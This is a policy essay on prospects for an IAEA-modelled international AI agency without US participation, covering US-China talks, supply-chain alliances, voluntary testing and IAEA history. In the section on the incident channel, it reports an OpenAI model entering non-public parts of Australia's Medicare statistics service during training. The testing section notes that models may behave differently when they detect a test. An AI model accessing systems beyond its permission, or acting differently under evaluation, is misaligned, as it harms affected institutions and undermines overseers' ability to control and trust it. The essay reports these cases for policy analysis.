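# International coordination on AI security without the United States: prospects for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA

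## The proposal and the problem of US absence

An international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) would set rules for the most capable AI systems and check that developers follow them. No such body exists. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Many governments and some AI companies favour international oversight. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The United States rejects global governance of AI. Most leading developers are American, so the agency would have to work without the country whose companies it would most need to inspect.

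### What AI security covers

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses "AI" as a catch-all for computational techniques that let machines solve problems that only human minds could solve before. AI security is a much narrower subject that covers protection against severe harm from advanced AI. The harm can come from people who misuse a model to attack others, from thieves who copy a model and strip out its safeguards, or from a model that acts in ways its operators cannot stop. Job losses, copyright and biased decisions matter too, but they fall outside the term, and most countries can legislate on them at home.

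Severe harms are harder to handle domestically because countries around the world use the same software. In 2026 Anthropic, a private developer in San Francisco, announced that its model Mythos posed a potential cyber risk worldwide. Mythos had found thousands of critical flaws in operating systems and other programs, the South Korean technology outlet DigitalToday reported. Whoever learns of such a flaw first can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic gave selected users early access, which determined who could start repairs first. China was not among them, and the market research firm IDC China warned that this could put Chinese cyber defences a generation behind Western ones.

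The US government later made a similar choice. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, in June. Fable 5 was available again by the start of July. No international body took part in either decision.

According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), American developers complain that Chinese firms use the outputs of leading US models to build rival systems at a fraction of the cost and with fewer guardrails. If they are right, strict rules in one country protect people only until someone elsewhere builds a similar model without the same safeguards.

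### Frontier models, training compute and verification

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a long task, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The frontier moves so fast that a treaty listing models by name would be out of date within months, so drafters look for something they can measure.

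They usually settle on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the training time in seconds, and the share of full speed that the chips actually reach. EU law, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days at full speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of full speed, which is nearer to what real training runs achieve.

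A compute threshold is convenient for a regulator because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, and a run of that size needs a building full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But compute measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

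Verification means checking that a party does what it agreed to do, and people find it the most difficult part of the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant or take an aircraft apart, as SiliconANGLE points out, but developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. A laboratory could therefore accept every rule and secretly keep racing its competitors.

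OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters in the United States. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to Google. Their main competitors, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. An agency that included every state except the United States and China would therefore have very few frontier developers to inspect, at least at their head offices.

### How the IAEA became the model

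The phrase "IAEA for AI" dates from the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the appeal that he and Anka Reuel had published in *The Economist* that April for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". Governments, large technology companies, universities and civil society would guide the agency and work together to find technical and political solutions. That sounds more like a research partnership than an inspectorate. The essay left the choice of model open, and Wright (2023), in *The world’s very big AI test*, noted that it named both the IAEA and, as a softer option, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel standards. The same week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI would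 eventually need treaties.

The idea reached the US Senate partly by accident, at a hearing on AI oversight on 16 May 2023. Beforehand, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Marcus privately that he liked the idea of an international agency. Marcus recalls replying that Altman should tell the Senate, but not expecting him to. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin worried that even a great American regulator would have no control over AI from abroad, and asked how to give an international body real authority. Marcus said that the diplomacy was above his pay grade. Altman then broke in to support him, admitted that calling for such a body sounded naive, and cited the IAEA as precedent.

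Altman thought the agency was workable because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors and "the power the US has over these companies". In his account, the United States would lead and set standards, and other countries would need to join in. The agency would therefore depend on American leverage. Durbin feared that foreign developers would be beyond the reach of an American regulator. By 2026, supporters of an agency had to ask instead how an international regulator could reach American developers.

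Six days after the hearing, OpenAI put the proposal in writing in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It concerned future systems far more capable than those of the day. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit a model's deployment and set requirements for its security. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this practical. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, individual countries could follow, and the agency would come last. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

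Guterres took up the idea in June 2023, when he told reporters that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. He added that only member states could create one. This is still the case, since a Secretary-General or a company can ask for a treaty body but cannot found one.

The model has drawn doubts since it was first proposed. In 2023, the business site Quartz pointed out that North Korea had joined the IAEA in 1974 and left in 1994, and that the agency's head had said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections. Progress since then has been slow. Bruun and colleagues found that many international talks on AI, peace and security in 2025 were still about agreeing on terms and naming concerns, although UN members did agree that year to establish a scientific panel.

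Altman raised the idea again on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We expect the world may need something like the IAEA", he said, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*, and it should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances change. This wording was more cautious than the 2023 text, which listed powers for such an agency. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he also said centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". According to Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, the summit shifted attention from safety to the spread and use of AI, and the United States endorsed its non-binding declaration while still opposing formal structures of global governance.

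In May 2026 OpenAI proposed a body led by the United States and including China. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. That access would give countries a reason to join, but only the technology's owners and the government that controls their exports can offer it. SiliconANGLE described the forum as a standards-setting body and called enforcement the open question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for something more prescriptive, closer to the US aviation regulator.

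In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published two weeks later, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), presented American state and federal rules as the groundwork for a "US-led global framework". Laboratory employees also look to Washington. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes an AI newsletter, reported on a statement in which about 1,337 people, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI progress.

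Outside the industry, opinion on the nuclear comparison is divided. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former president of Ireland and a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue that states have governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious disease, and must now do so for AI. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He doubted that anyone could govern what happens in Russia, China and the United States together. He would rather work with the leading companies on certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. Grossi objects to the breadth of such plans, so his objection might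 not apply to an agency that covers only a few very large models. But his alternative still needs the leading companies, most of which are American.

### Four kinds of absence

"Without the United States" can mean several things, and they do different damage.

1. Never joining: the United States stays outside from the start.
2. Leaving: it joins, takes part for some years and then withdraws.
3. Withholding: it keeps its seat but stops paying or cooperating.
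4. Obstructing: it works against the body, for instance by punishing its officials or pressing other states to stay away.

A body that the United States never joined has had to plan its budget and methods without American money or data, so it may be small but does not suffer a sudden loss. When the United States leaves an organisation, the organisation suddenly loses funds and staff it had come to rely on, but it keeps the rules and expertise from the years of membership. Withholding support while remaining a member can be worse than leaving where decisions need consensus, because the United States still has a vote. Obstruction is the only one of the four forms of absence that also makes membership more burdensome for other countries.

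One country can move between several of these forms of absence. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in 2011 but remained a member. It left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

The effect on an AI agency would depend on the form that US absence took. If the United States never joined, inspectors would have no right to enter a laboratory in California, but member states could still set conditions for American models sold in their markets, and American companies could cooperate voluntarily. If it joined and then left, the agency might keep its testing methods and trained inspectors but lose access to the newest models. If it stayed but withheld information, the agency could have full membership and no current information. If it obstructed the agency, it could forbid its companies to share anything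 with inspectors, or deny models and chips to countries that took part. That last possibility is speculative, since the agency does not exist, but the June order against Anthropic's models showed that Washington can cut off foreign access quickly.

The prospects for an AI agency without the United States depend largely on how international institutions have fared when the United States stayed away, walked out, stopped paying or fought them, and on whether those that survived still did their main job. They also depend on how well the nuclear model fits AI. The IAEA developed around particular materials, bargains and great-power interests, and an AI agency would need either the same supports or substitutes for them. An agency may not be the only route. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that it did not "necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set of controls had global effect.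 The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable models, and a market that American developers want to sell in. The effect of those rules on what companies and governments do outside Europe can be checked.

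## What the United States does instead: bilateral talks, a supply-chain alliance and voluntary accords

The US government discusses AI with other countries and has ways of testing models and deciding who may use them, but it opposes giving an international body authority over the technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, he took the same position when explaining a new dialogue with China, writing on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes him as rejecting any "globalist scheme of control", and notes that Washington has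 asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

President Trump took the same position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. His administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, a label that has caused some trouble with both China and Europe.

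### The arguments against a global body

Kratsios's main argument in 2025 was that the way to a good future with AI lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations" rather than bureaucratic management. One answer is that treaty bodies bind only states that agree to join, so joining is itself a use of sovereignty. Another is that most countries have no frontier developer and depend on models whose availability Washington can decide, as it did in June 2026. Even if both answers are right, the United States would have to let foreign inspectors near its companies' most valuable secrets, while countries without frontier developers would give up much less.

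The administration is also concerned about speed. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, rules that slow American laboratories make everyone less safe.

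But the heads of two of those laboratories chose to slow down that same month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar step, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious security risk. A developer that slows down alone gives up ground to rivals that may not follow, and it has no way to find out whether they have.

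American officials also fear that rivals would capture an international body. The administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) complained that such bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China does not oppose oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and this probably adds to American suspicion. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, EconoTimes notes. Yet staying away seems a poor remedy for capture, because a government cannot amend draft rules if it is absent from the negotiations.

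The last argument is that China would sign and then cheat. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warns that distrust between the US and Chinese governments could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

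Distrust is normally a reason to inspect. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials make a more modest case for contact, arguing that even talks give Washington some insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The doubt about Chinese compliance is still the hardest of these objections to answer, because no one has shown that inspectors could catch a laboratory training a model in secret. But that doubt applies even more to what Washington is doing instead, because a hotline that relies on each side to report its own accidents requires more trust than an inspection does.

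### The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met about AI risks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of safety talks in Beijing in May 2026, Chow reports. In September, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington.

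On 25 September, the last day of the visit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

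The Chinese government's version came out the next day and differs slightly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026). Since the two governments use different names for the subject of their dialogue, they may also differ on what counts as an incident.

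Neither text defines one. According to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats before the summit, but the fact sheet omits even that description. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes could still find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

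For an alert to work, a developer has to notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government, which decides whether the event is serious enough to share with a rival and how much to say. The government that receives the message has to judge whether it is true and complete without being able to send anyone to check. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He adds that the United States and China lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

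The channel also links only the United States and China. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. An alert from Washington to Beijing about such an event would not have helped Australia.

Chinese officials seem to have wanted something firmer. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time had been short in September and the two countries would take up specifics in November. The commentary calls for the two governments to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then agree which incidents to report,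 how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report comes closer to verification than anything in the White House text. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice in the discussion, which is roughly the shift Kratsios warned about.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue were narrower but went beyond accidents. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not mention this work. Sharing a testing method is useful, but neither government would learn from it whether the other had applied the method.

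It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and on 24 November Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next dialogue as set for November. If officials held a separate session by then, they did not publicise it. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

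The one substantive statement from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, but its account describes no specific mechanism. Such a promise would be very hard to check, because a commander who approves a machine's target list in two seconds is still "involved", and a foreign government could hardly tell that from an hour of deliberation.

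The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Abiri calls the AI safety channel a good first step but notes that it starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

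### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the US-led alliance on AI supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia among the first signatories. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed early in 2026, and the European Union joined in June.

The supply-chain alliance's founding declaration covers the whole chain from minerals and energy through chips to frontier models. Members say they will reduce risky dependencies and keep sensitive technology out of the hands of countries of concern, by which Washington chiefly means China. The declaration treats models, like chips, as goods to supply and protect. It sets no safety standards for models and gives no one the right to inspect a laboratory, and it would not help anyone find out whether a member's own developers were being careless.

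The alliance matters to the proposed AI agency because it includes the countries that an agency without the United States would need most. Advanced chips depend on several chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that those suppliers have leverage over everyone downstream. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean firms dominate other steps. Chip supply is one of the few forms of leverage these countries have over American developers. Through Pax Silica, Washington already coordinates with them to use that leverage against China.

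Members have not accepted every US proposal, however. In November the United States tried to turn the alliance into a broader economic security pact, which it hoped partners would endorse in San Francisco on the 15th. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to risks for their regulatory autonomy. The wording matters in practice because EU law places duties on providers of "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", and a pact that uses other terms could leave companies arguing about which text applies to them. The worry about autonomy is more basic, since a government that has promised to align its economic security policy with Washington may find it harder to enforce its own AI rules against American firms.

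### Company promises and tests before release

At home the administration relies mostly on cooperation from companies. Around the end of September Trump announced a voluntary accord to address concerns about AI, which the leaders of six large US technology companies signed. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, only days after the summit set up a dialogue, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two positions are just about compatible if "dialogue" means exchanging information and "work with" means accepting joint limits.

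The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Some earlier evidence supports this. In 2023 leading AI companies gave the Biden White House a set of voluntary commitments, including one to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), and 11 scored zero on that commitment. A company may do more than it discloses, especially about security, but outsiders, especially foreign governments, can't tell a company that keeps its promise quietly from one that ignores it.

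The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to their new models for testing before and after release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government access top models up to 30 days before release.

Of the American substitutes, this is the closest to an inspection, because officials can run the model themselves instead of reading a company's report about it. A month is enough to find out whether a model can write working attack software or give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Testing is less likely to reveal a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Testing at the end of development is also too late to stop someone from stealing the model during training, or to prevent accidents inside the company.

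Other countries get very little from the framework. They do not choose the tests and have no right to see the results. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework even to the American public.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models. They stayed offline worldwide until 1 July. The executive order issued in June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

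The Commerce Department meant to restrict foreign access to the models, but Americans lost access too. This may be because US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A company that does not know its users' nationalities may have no quick way to comply except to switch the model off for everyone.

The reason made no difference to customers abroad. Businesses in allied countries lost the models on the same day as those in China. The United States made the decision alone and allied governments had no procedure for contesting it, although Kratsios had defended national sovereignty at the UN. The Commerce Department needed only one order to one company, and it acted faster than any international agency could. The IAEA's board, for example, takes weeks to months to deal with a suspected violation.

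The episode also shows that compliance with an order to withdraw a commercial model is easy to check from abroad. Customers reach these models through the developer's servers, so anyone with an account could see that they had gone. The same check would fail for a model that the developer keeps for internal use, or for one whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall the copies.

Washington's chip restrictions also affect other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. A data centre in South-East Asia may therefore have to turn away a customer that the local government would allow. The most advanced chip that China can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip.

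Foreign governments could draw opposite conclusions from the June order. Some may stay close to Washington so that it does not cut them off next time, a bargain that Altman's US-led forum would make explicit. Others may want their own models, or an international body that would at least have to consult them. One order that lasted about 18 days is too little evidence to tell which response will be more common. But any government deciding whether to join an AI agency against American wishes now has to consider how long its economy could manage without American models.

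### Which organisations Washington has left

The second Trump administration has left many international organisations, and the official texts show how little this has had to do with AI. The main decisions of 2025 and early 2026 were these:

| Decision | Organisation or agreement | Effective | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | World Health Organization | 22 January 2026 | Guidance on AI in health care |
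| 20 January 2025 | Paris Agreement on climate change | 27 January 2026 | None |
| 4 February 2025 | UN Human Rights Council, where the United States held no seat at the time | At once | Resolutions on human rights and new technology |
| 22 July 2025 | UNESCO | 31 December 2026 | A 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI |
| 7 January 2026 | 66 further bodies, 31 of them in the UN system | Varies | A few do research or issue statements |

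The presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 accounts for most of the total. It lists bodies ranging from the UN climate convention to the International Cotton Advisory Committee. For UN entities, "withdrawal" can mean ending participation and funding as far as the law allows, because many are offices or commissions with no separate membership to give up.

Several bodies on the list do some work on AI. The UN University researches how to govern it, and the UN's trade and development body published a long report on AI and development in 2025. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, has issued statements on AI. None of them tests frontier models or sets binding rules for them, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has no inspectors to check compliance. The White House listed "global governance" among its complaints about the 66 bodies,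 so its motive overlaps with Kratsios's even where the subject is different.

The memorandum did not withdraw the United States from the IAEA, the OECD (whose AI principles the first Trump administration endorsed in 2019) or the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for networks. So Washington does not leave every technical body on principle, and it remains in the IAEA, the one that supporters of an AI agency most want to copy. There has never been an AI inspectorate, and if other countries created one now, the United States would most likely never join.

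## How the IAEA works and what it rests on

A member country that wants nuclear power, or radioactive isotopes for its hospitals and farms, can get help from the IAEA and buy reactors and fuel from states that make them. In return, the country lets inspectors check that none of the material goes into weapons. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) directs the agency both to enlarge "the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose.

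The agency has 180 member states and about 2,500 staff (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*). Many of those states have no reactors and no interest in nuclear weapons. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told the UN General Assembly's *71st Plenary Meeting* (1982) that these members cared mainly about food, health and water. At the time, only 15 to 20 per cent of the agency's technical aid went to nuclear power projects. Most of the rest paid for work such as breeding crops with radiation and sterilising insect pests, which gave poorer countries a reason to belong to the agency even though it would rarely need to inspect them.

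### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

The first American plan for nuclear control came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which concluded that inspectors could not keep the world safe while national governments ran their own nuclear industries. The committee wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to a new UN commission. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no great power should be able to veto the punishment.

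Stalin rejected Baruch's plan. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* explains that the Soviet government considered the veto essential and was also trying to build its own bomb as fast as it could. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its weapons until the new authority was working. Moscow proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls. The commission adopted a report along Baruch's lines on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote meant very little without Soviet support, because the plan was meant to stop the Soviet bomb programme.

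The United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. In 1946 Congress banned the exchange of nuclear information with other countries, and for several years the United States, Britain and Canada bought up almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. Some American officials thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. It tested one in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

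President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would deposit some of their fissile material with an agency, as if with a bank, for peaceful use elsewhere. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that this would spread material for bombs around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to tell the US Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technology better than the Secretary did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

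On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. It then changed the planned agency from a bank holding nuclear material to a clearing house for nuclear supplies, because it saw no point in putting an American stockpile under international custody if the Soviets kept all of theirs. Eight countries drafted a statute in Washington, intending to set up the agency first and invite others later. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and pledged 50 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use.

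Eight countries started building a nuclear inspectorate without the Soviet Union, which later joined. The order of events suggests that Moscow joined partly because the agency was going to exist anyway, although Stalin's death in 1953 probably mattered more. But the eight included the United States, and together they had most of the reactor technology and uranium outside the Soviet bloc, which other countries had good reason to want. A coalition that starts an AI agency without the United States would have much less to offer.

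### Whose ratification the Statute needed

The Statute would come into force once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. American ratification was therefore not legally necessary, and the agency could have started without either superpower if Canada, France, the United Kingdom and 15 other states had ratified. When the Statute took effect on 29 July 1957, 26 states had ratified it. Fischer writes that they included "those whose ratification was specifically required", which is slightly imprecise because the clause did not require any particular country to ratify. The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty were much stricter and listed every state whose ratification they required.

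It is hard to imagine the agency without American political support. The United States proposed it, led the drafting and modelled the inspection rules on its own bilateral nuclear agreements. It pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, compared with Britain's 20 kg, and promised to match all other countries' contributions. Most of this material never passed through the agency, because many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly and decide for themselves who got it. Even so, the promise of American reactors and fuel was much of what made membership attractive in 1957. The clause shows that the drafters of a security treaty can avoid giving any one country a veto over its start, but it is not evidence that this treaty could have done without American support.

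### The board, the budget and the Security Council

All members meet once a year in the General Conference, but the Board of Governors makes most decisions. It approves safeguards agreements and judges whether a state has broken one. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on the American side of the negotiations, wrote that the board was given this power because a few states would contribute nearly all the fissile material and uranium, and those states wrote the early drafts and expected to sit on the board (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957, *Atoms for Peace*).

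The board now has 35 members. Thirteen hold seats because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. India devised the rule for the technology seats. It names no countries, so if the United States left, the board could give its seat to the next most advanced member and continue its work.

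Money would be a bigger problem. The regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and the United States pays roughly a quarter of it and makes voluntary contributions as well. If Washington stopped paying, the other members would have to increase their dues by about a third to fill the gap. Di Sario reports that the agency has so far escaped the sharp cuts that hit other international bodies. Some observers credit President Trump's enthusiasm for nuclear energy and networking by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi. But flat budgets and inflation have reduced what the money buys, and Grossi's chief of cabinet complains that inspectors have to fly ten hours in economy class and then go straight to work.

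The Statute makes it easy to leave. A member can withdraw by writing to the United States, the government that keeps the treaty documents, and the text sets no waiting period. A member that stays but stops paying loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years.

When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the board. If the board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency can stop its own aid, ask for the return of materials it supplied and suspend the state's membership rights. Anything harsher, such as economic sanctions under UN authority, is up to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain each have a veto. Baruch had wanted to keep the veto out of nuclear enforcement,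 but the Soviet Union restored it by proposing the link to the Council.

The agency therefore provides evidence to governments, which may or may not act on it. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that enforcement depends on what individual states want, above all the superpowers. The IAEA has never had the power to enforce compliance itself, though supporters of an AI agency sometimes talk as if a body modelled on it would.

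### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the five exempt states

Joining the IAEA does not by itself require a country to admit inspectors. The only firm duty of membership is to pay dues, and safeguards apply automatically only to things the agency helped to supply. In the 1960s, most inspections happened because a country selling a reactor insisted on them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, but they keep the right to civil nuclear technology. The treaty defines the nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in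 good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

The IAEA could take on safeguards under the NPT partly because of a late addition to its Statute. At the final conference in 1956, Thailand, evidently prompted by the United States, proposed also letting the agency inspect any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates doubted that any government would ask. Fischer notes that the clause later became a legal basis for NPT safeguards, so almost every country has now made such a request.

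The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections. Each has voluntarily offered to open some civil plants, and the IAEA selects a few of them. Its conclusion about these states is therefore narrow. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA found that safeguarded material in selected facilities that year had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn, as the states' agreements allow.

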